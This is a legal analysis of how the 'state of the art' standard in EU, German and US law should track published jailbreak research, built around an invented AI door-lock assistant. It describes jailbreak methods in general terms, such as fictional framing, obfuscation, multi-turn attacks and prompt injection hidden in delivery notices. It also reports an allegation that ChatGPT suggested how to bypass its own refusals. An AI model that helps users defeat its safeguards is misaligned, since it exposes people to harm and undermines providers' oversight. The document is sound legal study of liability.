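# How a legal "state of the art" standard should track research on attacks against AI

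## What "state of the art" means in law, and what a jailbreak is

"State of the art" is a legal measure of technical knowledge or practice at a given time. Legislators use it so that protection keeps up with technology without yearly amendments to the statute. It appears in laws on data protection, network security, machinery, medical devices and industrial emissions. How advanced the knowledge or practice must be differs from law to law, and hardly any law defines the term. For most products that vagueness is tolerable, because techniques change slowly and a court can work out afterwards what the state of the art was at the time.

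Providers of AI systems are in a more awkward position, because researchers regularly publish new ways of making these systems do what their providers wanted to prevent. (A provider is the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under its name; product liability law calls it the manufacturer.) Each publication may raise the provider's baseline, meaning the least protection it must have in place at a given date to meet its legal duty. If the baseline has gone up, someone has to decide how quickly the provider must catch up, and it is not obvious who.

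### An excuse and a duty

Lawyers use "state of the art" in two ways that are easy to confuse. Schmitz's University of Luxembourg study, *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, finds the first in the law on compensation for harm, where a manufacturer can plead the state of the art as a defence. The second is in security law, where the state of the art is a level of protection that an organisation has to reach or at least consider.

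Article 7(e) of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) contains the development risk defence. A producer escapes liability for a defective product by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, when the product went into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The producer's precautions are irrelevant. Even a careful producer loses the defence if accessible research had already exposed the flaw, and carelessness does not defeat it if nobody could have found the flaw.

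The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 text for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It keeps the defence but extends it beyond the moment of sale to cover the period in which the product stays within the manufacturer's control. The recitals, the numbered reasons before the articles, are reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024). They define the standard as "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", regardless of what the company itself knew.

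Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires those who process personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The EU's first network security directive, of 2016, put a similar duty on operators of essential services. Schmitz treats the state of the art in these laws as objective, so it does not vary with an organisation's budget. The laws address money separately, in their wording on cost and proportionality. The duty also changes over time. Article 25 of the GDPR applies both when an organisation plans its processing and while it carries it out, so Schmitz concludes that compliance requires constant monitoring.

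None of this specifies what an engineer should install. *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*, a notice from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, notes that the GDPR and national security laws require the state of the art without explaining it in detail. Legislators omit the detail deliberately. Technology develops faster than legislation, as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) puts it, so a statute that listed concrete measures would soon be out of date. The BSI adds that an organisation under the German duty may choose different precautions if they protect equally well.

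A published attack can end the excuse on the day it appears, because it adds to what people can know about defects. It does not by itself add a protective measure, so a duty to use the best measures available seems to stay the same until someone has a better one. Anyone who assumes that the duty changes on the same day may be wrong by months or years.

### Three levels of protection

German law grades technical requirements into three levels, which go back to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a ruling on a nuclear reactor. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Handbuch der Rechtsförmlichkeit* (2024), the justice ministry's manual for people who draft federal laws, defines them roughly as follows:

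- The generally accepted rules of technology (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*) are techniques that the prevailing opinion in the trade considers suitable and that have generally proved themselves in practice.
- The state of the art (*Stand der Technik*) is the level of advanced techniques that, in the prevailing opinion of leading experts, make it appear certain that the law's goal will be reached; they must have proved themselves in practice or, failing that, should if possible have come through a practical trial.
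- The state of science and technology (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*) is the level of the most advanced techniques that leading experts consider necessary in the light of the latest defensible scientific findings.

Drafters choose among the three levels according to the danger. The lowest level suits moderate dangers, or dangers that engineers have long known how to control, and the highest suits very great ones. Schmitz adds that at the highest level, the latest science counts even if the technique is not yet feasible or available. EU law often says "best available techniques" where German law says *Stand der Technik*. *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office (BAFU), found the same three types of clause in EU and Swiss law.

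The top German level, "state of science and technology", requires protective measures. It is easily confused with the product liability phrase "state of scientific and technical knowledge", which describes what anyone could have found out about a defect.

Techniques also move from level to level as they age. According to a guideline that the German IT security association TeleTrusT published in cooperation with ENISA (Bartels, Barth and colleagues, 2023), a measure usually starts out as research and becomes state of the art when it comes onto the market. As it spreads, it becomes part of the generally accepted rules. Eventually experts stop recognising it, and nobody should use it any more.

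Market entry is a fairly easy test to meet. The Bundesministerium der Justiz looks for proof in practice, or at least a successful trial where one is possible. A defence can therefore meet the first test on the day the first vendor ships it, but meet the second only later, when there is a record of it working.

### Jailbreaks, jailbreak classes and safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI system do what its safeguards should prevent. Most of the systems discussed here run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to users. Without further training, a model might help with a burglary as readily as with a harmless task. Providers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures against misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they often run separate filters over its inputs and outputs. If the model can operate equipment,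 they can also limit which commands it may give or have it ask for a code first.

Trained refusal differs from an ordinary access check. A password check, for example, compares two strings and gives the same answer every time, whereas refusal is a tendency the model has learned from examples. A request that looks unlike those examples may therefore get through. An attacker might present the request as fiction, put it into a form that the filter does not recognise, or spread it over a long conversation.

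Each of those methods defines a jailbreak class, a family of jailbreaks that share one method. The class is the sensible unit for legal purposes, because a provider can often block one wording within hours and remain vulnerable to thousands of variants of the same method. It would be odd for the legal standard to change with every wording. It could more plausibly change when a method is published, because publication reveals to everyone, including the provider, that a whole type of safeguard has a weakness.

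Researchers usually measure a jailbreak's strength by its attack success rate, the share of test attempts that get past the safeguards. This rate describes single attempts, but attackers can often try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing a 5% success rate would have a better than even chance of getting through at least once in fourteen tries. So a defence can greatly lower the success rate and still leave the vulnerability exploitable, which is less common with an ordinary software patch.

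Prompt injection is a related problem in which the instructions are hidden in content that the system reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The person using the system may well be the victim. For example, someone who talks an assistant into opening a door is jailbreaking it, whereas someone who hides the instruction in a delivery notice that the assistant later reads on a resident's behalf is using prompt injection.

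The term "prompt injection" is not used uniformly. The US standards agency NIST (2025) published a taxonomy of attacks on AI, and the OECD summary of it lists both direct and indirect prompt injection. The direct kind, where the attacker addresses the model directly, overlaps with jailbreaking. The term is clearer if reserved for hidden instructions, because the defences differ. The system has to recognise a jailbreak as a request it should refuse, and an injection as text that has no authority to instruct it.

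The legal classification of jailbreaks is not quite settled. The EU's AI Act separates robustness, which concerns accidental errors, from cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) puts language-model jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity. That seems right for an outsider who has no permission to use the system, but it fits less well for a paying customer who wants more from a chatbot than the provider allows, since the Act's cybersecurity clause for high-risk systems refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties".

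### What the publication of a class changes

When researchers publish a new jailbreak class, three things can change, and they seldom all change on the same day.

Perhaps a handful of people know that the method works before it is published. As soon as it is published, anyone who follows the field can find out, and a provider can test its own system against it.

Knowing about an attack does not mean being able to stop it. Some attack papers propose no defence, and a proposed defence may turn out to be weak. According to the OECD, the NIST taxonomy lists mitigations for each category of attack and assesses their limits. Even a good defence begins as research, so on the scale that Bartels and colleagues use, it is not yet state of the art when the paper proposing it comes out.

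Trade practice tends to change last, because competitors have to notice a new defence, test it on their own models, accept any loss of speed or increase in wrongly refused requests, and ship it. Trade practice matters most where a law refers to generally accepted rules, and it also gives standards writers something to codify.

Publication can also change the baseline by discrediting safeguards that providers already use. Bartels and colleagues advise against further use of measures that attackers have compromised, even if those measures are still on sale. This advice is easy to follow when a replacement exists, but otherwise the provider can only keep using a weakened safeguard, switch off the function it protects or withdraw the product.

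People who disagree about when the baseline rises are mostly disagreeing about which of these changes should count. Their positions come down to five rules:

- Under the knowledge rule, the baseline rises when researchers publish the attack.
- Under the availability rule, the baseline rises when a defence has proved itself in practice and providers can obtain it.
- Under the weighing rule, a court or regulator fixes the baseline case by case, by setting a defence's cost against the risk it removes.
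- Under the consensus rule, the baseline rises when a recognised standard or code adopts the defence.
- Under the response rule, the law fixes how fast a provider must react to a known weakness, and not how strong its defence must be.

### The door-lock example

An invented case lets us compare the rules on the same facts. A company sells an AI voice assistant that controls a home's front door, with safeguards meant to stop it from opening the door to strangers. The company can update the assistant after sale. It puts the product on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and sixty days later researchers publish a class of jailbreaks that opens the lock. Day 0 is the day of publication.

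| Date | Event | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days before day 0 | The assistant goes on sale | |
| Day 0 | Researchers publish the jailbreak class | Knowledge of the flaw |
| Day 45 | A paper reports a defence that cuts attack success from 60% to 5% | A fix, on paper |
| Day 100 | Intruders use the class, injure a resident and copy personal data | First harm |
| By day 150 | Two of four comparable makers use the defence | Trade practice |
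| Day 400 | Intruders use the class again, injure a resident and copy personal data | Second harm |
| Month 18 | A code of practice names the defence | Written agreement |
| Month 36 | A harmonised standard names the defence | Official standard |

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the European Commission's request. Anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The company has not installed the defence before either break-in. On day 100, the defence has been public for 55 days. By day 400, half of the comparable makers have used it for at least 250 days, and the code is still about five months away.

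Several of these facts matter under the new product liability directive. Software counts as a product, and the recitals in EU Monitor say that AI providers should be treated as manufacturers, so the company cannot argue that it merely supplies a service. Because the company can send updates, the assistant remains within its control after the sale. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce liability if the product was defective, so it does not help the company much that criminals did the damage.

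The two kinds of harm fall under different laws. The directive covers personal injury and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. Copying is neither destruction nor corruption, and the recitals distinguish data leaks and privacy infringements from the damage the directive covers. The residents would have to rely on the GDPR for the copied data, provided that the company processes the data itself, as the operator of a connected assistant normally does. After a single break-in, the company could therefore invoke the state of the art as a defence to the injury claim, but would also have a duty under the GDPR to take it into account when securing the data.

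## The view that publication is enough: product liability

When the injured residents sue, product liability law will give the company very little room to argue that on day 100 nobody had a proven defence against the attack. A manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes even if it took every precaution it could, and the development risk defence frees it only if nobody could have discovered the defect. Once researchers have published a jailbreak class, anybody can discover the defect. People who favour the knowledge rule conclude that the provider carries the risk from then on, whether or not a fix exists.

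The legal argument reflects a view about who should bear the loss. The burglars have usually vanished or have no money, so the loss falls on either the resident or the company. The resident had no way of testing the assistant. The company decided to connect a language model to a front door, earns money from it, and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers. It can also switch off voice unlocking within hours. On this view, it would be odd for the resident to bear losses that occur during the months engineers spend looking for a remedy.

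### Who would narrow or abolish the defence

The European Commission's 1976 proposal made producers liable even for defects that nobody could have known about. The European Parliament asked for an exception for such defects in 1979. After a long dispute, the member states agreed to include this defence in the 1985 directive but let each state leave it out. Luxembourg and Finland did so. Spain excluded it for medicines and food, and France and Germany for blood products and pharmaceuticals, according to Izquierdo Grau in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*.

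Izquierdo Grau, a private-law scholar who wrote while the new directive was still a draft, would allow the defence for medicines and food but almost nowhere else. He cites Borghetti, Machnikowski and the Commission's 2019 expert group on liability, who argue that a producer who sells a product knowing that it may behave unpredictably should bear that risk. He extends the argument to attacks by outsiders. Manufacturers can update their products after sale, and the EU's cybersecurity agency must keep a public database of vulnerabilities, so he finds it hard to imagine a weakness that nobody could have detected or foreseen.

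Izquierdo Grau reports that most consumer and business organisations in the Commission's consultation opposed removing the defence. This makes the position of consumer organisations harder to classify, since one would expect them to favour removal.

### Discovering a defect and avoiding it

Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive depends on the word "discovered" and does not mention preventing or repairing a defect, so it does not protect a company that knows of a flaw but cannot fix it. Many providers are in that position just after a jailbreak paper is published.

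The UK implemented the clause in its own words, which excused a producer from liability if makers of similar products could not have been expected to find the defect. The Commission sued because it thought this turned strict liability back into liability for negligence. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the action because the Commission could not point to any British ruling that had misapplied the wording. But the court read the defence strictly, holding producers to the most advanced knowledge from any industry, whatever safety practices their own industry follows, as long as that knowledge was accessible when they put the product into circulation. Austria's supreme court, the OGH (2024), does not let a manufacturer plead that it personally lacked access to the latest science.

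Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the European court in the British case, said that a single isolated opinion in the scientific literature is enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if every other expert disagrees. But he would excuse a European manufacturer for missing a study that was not accessible, such as one published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. Jailbreak researchers mostly post their papers in English on public servers, so providers will rarely have this excuse. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation has narrowed the exception further.

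An English judge, Mr Justice Burton, later suggested a more modern Manchuria: unpublished research that a company keeps in its own laboratory. If that is right, a jailbreak that a rival's testers found and kept to themselves does not count against the provider, and it starts to count when somebody publishes it. (A provider that sat on its own finding would have trouble under the ordinary law of negligence.)

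Burton's case is the clearest authority for the knowledge rule. Legal Guide's *Product Liability II* records that 114 people caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products from March 1988 onwards. Doctors, but not patients, knew that about one bag in a hundred carried the virus. The blood service did not screen donations for it until September 1991, and argued that it could not have found the virus in the particular bag that infected each claimant.

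Burton rejected the argument in *A vs National Blood Authority* (2001), a judgment available from the Infected Blood Inquiry. The defence protects producers against unknown risks. Once accessible information has revealed a risk, a producer who carries on "continues to produce and supply at his own risk", even if no test can identify the dangerous item. According to Hansard (2001), the government decided not to appeal because it did not want to prolong the claimants' uncertainty.

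A provider facing jailbreaks is in a fairly close position to the blood service, which knew that some bags were infected but not which ones. The provider likewise knows that some inputs will get past its safeguards but can't identify them all. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 1995 over a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The bottler had run seven inspections, in line with the latest technology, but lost the defence because it was common knowledge that reusable bottles of fizzy water can burst. The headnote in HVBG's *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1996) limits the defence to design flaws and excludes flaws in a single item. A jailbreak usually exploits a design flaw, so a provider could at least try to plead the defence.

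### Where avoidability comes back in

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective before any defence matters, and at that stage it is harder to exclude the fact that nobody could have done better. Burton tried to exclude it completely. He thought the public's legitimate expectation concerns how safe the blood is, not the precautions behind it, so he held that it did not matter whether the service could have avoided the infection or what that would have cost. Otherwise, he thought, the claimant would in effect have to fight a negligence case.

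However, the product in Burton's case was what he called non-standard, a bad bag among good ones. An AI assistant would be a standard product, because every copy shares the same weakness. Burton said that avoidability was irrelevant for standard products too, but he expected those cases to be more complex, and he allowed courts to compare a standard product with others on the market. In two later cases about artificial hips, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), the High Court treated avoidability as potentially relevant to whether a product is defective. Those judges disagreed with Burton about defectiveness, but not about his reading of the development risk defence.

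German law makes the same separation. In *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), a case before the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), a driver sued a car maker after side airbags went off without a collision. The court set aside the appeal court's decision and sent the case back. It held that a manufacturer must use the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible at the time of sale, even if the rest of the industry does not. If no measure can remove the danger, a court must ask whether the manufacturer should have sold the product at all, considering how likely and serious the harm is and how useful the product is. Austrian courts use much the same formula, as in the ruling on a car's auxiliary heater discussed in Spitzer's *Haftung des Autoherstellers für eine „brandgefährliche“ Standheizung* (2010).

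So a German provider with no working safeguard can still argue that its product was not defective. It would have to show that the product was worth selling despite the known weakness and that it gave adequate warning. This argument is good for airbags, because they save lives, but much weaker for a product that saves people the trouble of finding their keys.

### How general must the known risk be?

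In the airbag ruling, the court also held that the risk that has to be unknown is the general one that comes with the chosen design, not the particular fault that caused the accident. In a 2013 water heater case, reproduced in Omnilex (2013), the same court repeated that the defence covers only defects that the science and technology of the time could not reveal. Neither the heater's safety mark nor a clean result in a spot check helped its maker.

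This creates a difficulty for the knowledge rule that its supporters tend to overlook. If the relevant risk is the general one, "people can talk language models out of their safeguards", everybody in the industry knew it long before the assistant went on sale, so the company had no defence from launch and publication of the new class on day 0 made no difference. If the relevant risk is "this method works against assistants of this type", the company keeps its defence until publication on day 0.

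Courts have not settled which description applies to AI. Izquierdo Grau leans towards the broad one when he says that AI's unpredictability is itself a known risk. But he moves rather quickly from the fact that such products have vulnerabilities to the conclusion that someone could have discovered the one at issue. If knowing that any software can have flaws were enough to defeat the defence, it would never succeed for software, and the legislators' decision to keep it in 2024 would have been pointless. This favours the narrower description, at least for a method that really was new. The broad description seems right for a variation on a known method, because a provider that trained its model to resist role-play attacks should expect better ones.

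On either description, then, publication is sufficient to end the defence. On the broad one it is often unnecessary.

### What changes with the new directive

Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), governs products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It can also replace the 1985 directive for an older product if an update or the system's continued learning substantially modifies it, because the law then treats the product as newly marketed.

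The directive covers software in the cloud as well as on a device, and its recitals give a voice assistant that controls other products as an example of a digital service that counts as a component. The directive does not treat information as a product, but this would not help the door-lock company much, because its assistant opened a door. A provider whose jailbroken chatbot gave someone dangerous text could argue that the harm came from the content. It is still unclear how courts will separate a defective AI system from its harmful output, and this matters a lot because so much jailbreak research is about extracting text. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for it.

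A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. Courts look at all the circumstances, and several of those on the directive's list bear on jailbreaks:

- the effect of other products in the same smart home
- cybersecurity requirements that affect safety
- the product's failure to prevent damage, if preventing damage is its whole purpose
- the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control, if that was later than the sale

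The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example of a product with a protective purpose, and a lock seems to qualify too. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product non-defective. But a better product or a later update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so a claimant cannot win just by citing the paper from day 45.

The later cut-off is the most important change for this topic. The 1985 text counted only knowledge that existed when the product was put into circulation, so someone who bought the assistant 60 days before publication could not use the paper against the company. Article 11(1)(e) of the new directive can remove that obstacle, because it also covers the period when the product was under the manufacturer's control.

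The article is imperfectly drafted. It puts "or" between the time of sale and the period of control, so a company might claim that it may choose whichever suits it. But the recital on the defence mentions only the period of control, and the extension would achieve nothing if the manufacturer could opt out of it. Control may also continue long after an accident, but it would make no sense to hold a company to research that appeared after the harm. The sensible reading is that knowledge counts up to the day of the damage.

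Manufacturers have another defence, that the defect arose only after the sale. The company might say that its assistant was safe until researchers showed burglars how to exploit it. Article 11(2) rules out this defence if the defect lies in software under the manufacturer's control or in the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not itself require updates (for most connected products, the Cyber Resilience Act does), but a manufacturer that issues none is liable for the resulting damage.

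Article 11(2) refers only to the defence about later defects, so an AI provider can still plead the development risk defence, which is that nobody could have discovered the flaw. The law-firm blog Product Law Perspective is therefore mistaken to list software and missing updates as cases in which that defence is no longer available. Izquierdo Grau's conclusion that a manufacturer in control of its product cannot plead development risks also goes further than the final text.

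The burglars' part in the harm does not reduce the company's liability, but the resident's own fault can, for instance if the resident negligently failed to install an update the company had sent out. The company cannot exclude its liability in its terms of use.

Proof would be the resident's main practical problem, because the evidence is on the company's servers. A resident with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Another presumption covers obvious malfunctions in foreseeable use, such as an exploding bottle, but it fits a burglary poorly because the recitals tie foreseeable use to lawful behaviour. The presumption for technically complex cases is more promising, because the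 resident has to show only that a defect was likely and need not explain how the AI system works. The company may rebut each of these presumptions.

### Opt-outs, national laws and the argument over more

Member states can still abolish the development risk defence, though less freely than before. A state that already excludes it may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of product, serve a public interest such as security or health, and be proportionate. The state must also notify the Commission of its plan and wait six months, unless the Commission gives its non-binding opinion earlier. A government could use this procedure to remove the defence for AI systems that control locks, for example. The maker of the same assistant would then face different risks in different countries, as Izquierdo Grau feared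 when he saw the Council's draft.

The member states also have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, the residents cannot enforce the directive directly against the company, because a directive binds only states. The country's courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Parties in the European Parliament are arguing about whether product liability is enough. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would mainly have made fault easier to prove, and it would have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability, such as victims of discrimination. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new rules in an October debate. Kim van Sparrentak,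 a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, and wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

Party only partly explains the division. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, names Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, among the members who see gaps in the law. Stanciuc reports that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

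Van Sparrentak identifies a real gap in how the law covers testing. The product directive applies once a company has put a product on the market or into service, so it may not cover a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it. For a commercial product like the door assistant, Kokalari's argument is more convincing, at least for physical injury, because the new product directive already treats the assistant's maker like the maker of the charger.

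### The United States: knowledge is usually not enough

American law would treat the first break-in differently. Product liability is state law, and many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant normally has to show that such an alternative existed. A jailbreak paper proves the risk without supplying an alternative, so the design standard tends to rise when a workable defence appears, which is close to the availability rule.

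The alternative design need not prevent jailbreaks, though. The residents could argue that the assistant should have required a code before opening the door, and any engineer could have built that before day 0. Some states also require less of claimants. In California, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

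Knowledge matters more directly for warnings, and New Jersey's supreme court took two different positions on it within two years. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos companies said that nobody had known of the danger when they sold their products. The court did not allow this as a defence to failure-to-warn claims. That goes beyond the knowledge rule, since a company would be liable even before the danger was published. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), about an antibiotic that discoloured children's teeth, the court limited *Beshada* to its circumstances. It judged the manufacturer by the knowledge reasonably available when it distributed the drug, and made the manufacturer prove when that knowledge had become available. It also held that later knowledge can create a duty to warn existing customers.

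*Feldman* has been by far the more influential of the two. Under its rule, publication could oblige the assistant's company to tell customers about the problem promptly, but the company's liability for the design would depend on whether it had a safer option.

The current chatbot suits raise a different issue, because the person who bypassed the safeguards is often the person who was harmed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The ruling did not depend on whether anyone had bypassed the safeguards.

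The issue arises in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of another teenager filed in California in August 2025. OpenAI answered that the boy had misused ChatGPT and that its terms forbid users to bypass its safeguards. The parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested how to get past its refusals.

Whether a misuse defence should succeed depends largely on foreseeability. Under California law, misuse relieves a manufacturer of all liability only if it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. That is hard to argue when the class of jailbreak has been published, and harder if the company's own product recommended the method. The user's conduct may still reduce the damages. European courts would probably reach a similar result, since the new directive counts some misuse as foreseeable use, giving children's behaviour as an example, but allows a reduction for the injured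 person's own fault. Neither the defence nor the reduction would help the door-lock company, because its customers did nothing wrong.

### Objections

A paper does not by itself make a provider liable, because the claimant still has to show that this assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This answers the provider's objection that a paper is not a proven defect, since researchers may have tested other models or chosen the results that looked best, and Tesauro's isolated opinion might turn out to be wrong. If the method does not work on the assistant, no one can use it to break in, and there is no claim. The paper becomes relevant only after a real break-in, when the provider argues that no one could have known of the flaw. By then the court has far better evidence of the flaw than the paper contained.

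The worry about hindsight is more serious. After an accident, a lawyer searching the literature can nearly always find an earlier paper that seems to predict it, and the warning looks much clearer than it did among thousands of other papers. Izquierdo Grau concedes that it is difficult to reconstruct the state of knowledge at an earlier time. Supporters of the rule can reply that papers are dated, so a court at least does not have to guess when a finding became public, and that the manufacturer is better placed than its customers to follow the literature.

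That reply works well for a paper that demonstrates the method the burglars used, but badly for a vague remark that models might be vulnerable to something similar. A court could ask whether a competent reader at the time could have used the publication to find the flaw in the product. This test stays close to the wording of the defence, which requires knowledge that makes discovery possible. It would also prevent liability for flaws that someone had only speculated about.

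The European Economic and Social Committee warned in 1979 that insurance against unforeseeable risks would be expensive and might discourage innovation. The Commission answered in the same year that without liability the consumer would have to "bear the risk of the unknown". Both statements concern risks that nobody has discovered. Once an attack has been published, the insurer can read the paper too, and can raise the premium or insist that the company switch off the function. Tesauro thought that producers should deal with foreseeable risks through more research or insurance.

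Insurers dislike correlated losses, and a single class of jailbreak can expose every home with the same assistant in the same week, whereas car accidents happen more or less independently. An insurer might cap its cover or refuse it, and a small company could fail after one bad month, leaving later victims with nothing. The legislators evidently thought the availability of insurance was worth watching, because the Commission's periodic reviews of the directive must cover product liability insurance. Luxembourg and Finland have managed without the development risk defence for decades, which is mildly reassuring, but that experience comes mostly from ordinary goods, which do not fail all at once. This objection is a stronger reason for compulsory insurance or a compensation fund than for leaving the loss with the residents who were burgled.

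Strict liability is also limited in scope, because it only settles who pays after an injury. It does not determine which safeguard an engineer should install, and a company may lawfully keep selling and pay for the harm unless another law forbids it. In the blood case, Burton's ruling that the service had to pay did not depend on whether it had done anything wrong. A regulator who fines a company for inadequate security is judging the company's conduct, and failing to have a defence that did not exist is a poor basis for a fine. The knowledge rule is convincing for compensation, but it does not follow that it should govern security duties.

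### The door lock under the knowledge rule

The company should have to compensate the resident who was hurt on day 100. The assistant was still under the company's control, so the paper of day 0 counts, and the development risk defence fails. A court would very probably also find the assistant defective, since people may expect that a device that controls their front door will not let in a stranger who knows what to say. It makes no difference that the proposed fix was only 55 days old and had no record in practice, because if the company didn't trust it, it could have disabled voice unlocking or required a code.

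The company is also liable for the claim from day 400. Half of the comparable makers had adopted the defence by then, which makes defectiveness easier to prove, but under this rule the company was already liable.

The rule produces surprising results for earlier dates. Suppose burglars had found the method and used it ten days before publication. The company could plead that nobody could have discovered the flaw. It might win if the court defined the risk as this particular method, but it would lose if the court defined the risk as the general one that people can manipulate language models. If the company had sold the assistant shortly before the new directive took effect, the 1985 text would apply, and the outcome would depend on what was known on the sale date. The resident injured on day 100 could then lose to a defence that a neighbour with a slightly newer assistant would defeat.

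## The view that only proven defences count: engineering law

Strict liability can make the door-lock company pay for harm without specifying what its engineers must build. Paying damages often costs less than preventing the harm, as the German legal scholar Marburger pointed out in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (1981), so a manufacturer that considered only its own costs would stop improving its product too early. Marburger wanted liability to supplement technical safety law that sets the required protection before anyone gets hurt.

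Engineers can follow such a law only if it requires things they can build or buy. This is the main argument for the availability rule, under which a provider must use the best working defence it can obtain. A paper on a new defence contains a method and some test results, usually on models other than the provider's own, so somebody still has to find out whether the method works on the provider's model, how often it blocks legitimate users and whether attackers can adapt to it.

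If the law made providers adopt defences straight from the literature, some would replace a safeguard whose weaknesses they know with one that nobody has seriously attacked yet. Regulators also need a definite basis for fining a company, and the fact that its competitors have been running a filter for months is a much better basis than a paper proposing one.

A provider cannot satisfy the rule just by following industry practice, because the best working defence may be one that most of its competitors have not installed.

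### The Kalkar decision

The classic justification for open-ended technical terms in statutes comes from a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could get a licence only if it took every precaution necessary in light of existing science and technology. An appeal court doubted that a phrase this vague was enough for a technology with such grave consequences. It thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

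In 1978 the judges unanimously upheld the act. They held that the precision a statute needs depends on its subject, and that reactor technology was developing too quickly for fixed rules, which would hold back improvements in both safeguards and reactors. An open phrase gives citizens "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" because the required level of safety rises as knowledge advances.

The judges admitted that this creates uncertainty, because agencies, and the courts in a dispute, have to work out what the statute requires. In the full decision, which Taiwan's Judicial Yuan publishes in Chinese translation, the court expected the uncertainty to shrink as the executive issues regulations, agencies settle into a practice and courts decide cases.

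The argument seems even stronger for jailbreaks, since safeguards for language models change faster than reactors do. But the Kalkar court could rely on a licensing authority that examined each plant before construction. Most AI products go on sale without such an examination, so the provider has to interpret the open phrase on its own and may learn only after an incident that it guessed wrong. Critics in Marburger's day complained that open terms overtaxed agencies and courts and left investors in large projects without legal certainty, and he took the complaint seriously.

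### What follows at each level

The court compared the three levels of German technical law, and a missing safeguard has different consequences at each.

At the lowest level, the generally accepted rules of technology, an agency only has to establish what most practitioners think. This makes the agency's work easier, but the court noted that the law then always trails technical development. Written industry standards do not solve this problem, because they may themselves lag behind accepted practice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held this in 1998, according to *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting. A provider held to this level could wait until most of its competitors had adopted a jailbreak defence before adopting it.

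At the middle level, the state of the art, a technique can count before the trade has generally accepted it. This makes the agency's job harder, because it has to enter the experts' disputes to determine what is necessary, suitable and avoidable. Marburger's minimum requirement is that experiments make a measure's practical suitability appear assured, even if the measure is not yet widespread. The availability rule corresponds to this level.

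The Atomic Energy Act uses the highest level, the state of science and technology. The operator must take the precautions that are necessary according to the latest science, and if engineers cannot yet build them, the authority must refuse the licence. Under the full decision, present technical feasibility does not limit what is necessary. The lack of a known defence therefore counts against the operator, whereas at the middle level it usually counts in the operator's favour. If a legislature put AI door locks at the highest level, a published class of jailbreaks with no known remedy would stop new approvals until somebody found one.

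Even the strictest level excludes untested ideas. Marburger would consider an outsider's findings as readily as the prevailing view, but only if experiments support them. Otherwise, the strictest level would rest on the least reliable knowledge and might increase the danger. Marburger's requirement is more demanding than Tesauro's isolated-opinion test in product liability. A reproducible jailbreak meets it as tested knowledge of a danger, but the defence proposed in the same paper may be only a hypothesis.

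The court did not demand absolute safety either. It allowed a licence if damage was practically ruled out according to the state of science and technology, and the more serious the possible harm, the less likely it had to be. Everyone has to live with the remaining uncertainty. A safeguard that lets through one attack in twenty would fall far short of this standard.

### The middle level in emissions, machinery and infrastructure law

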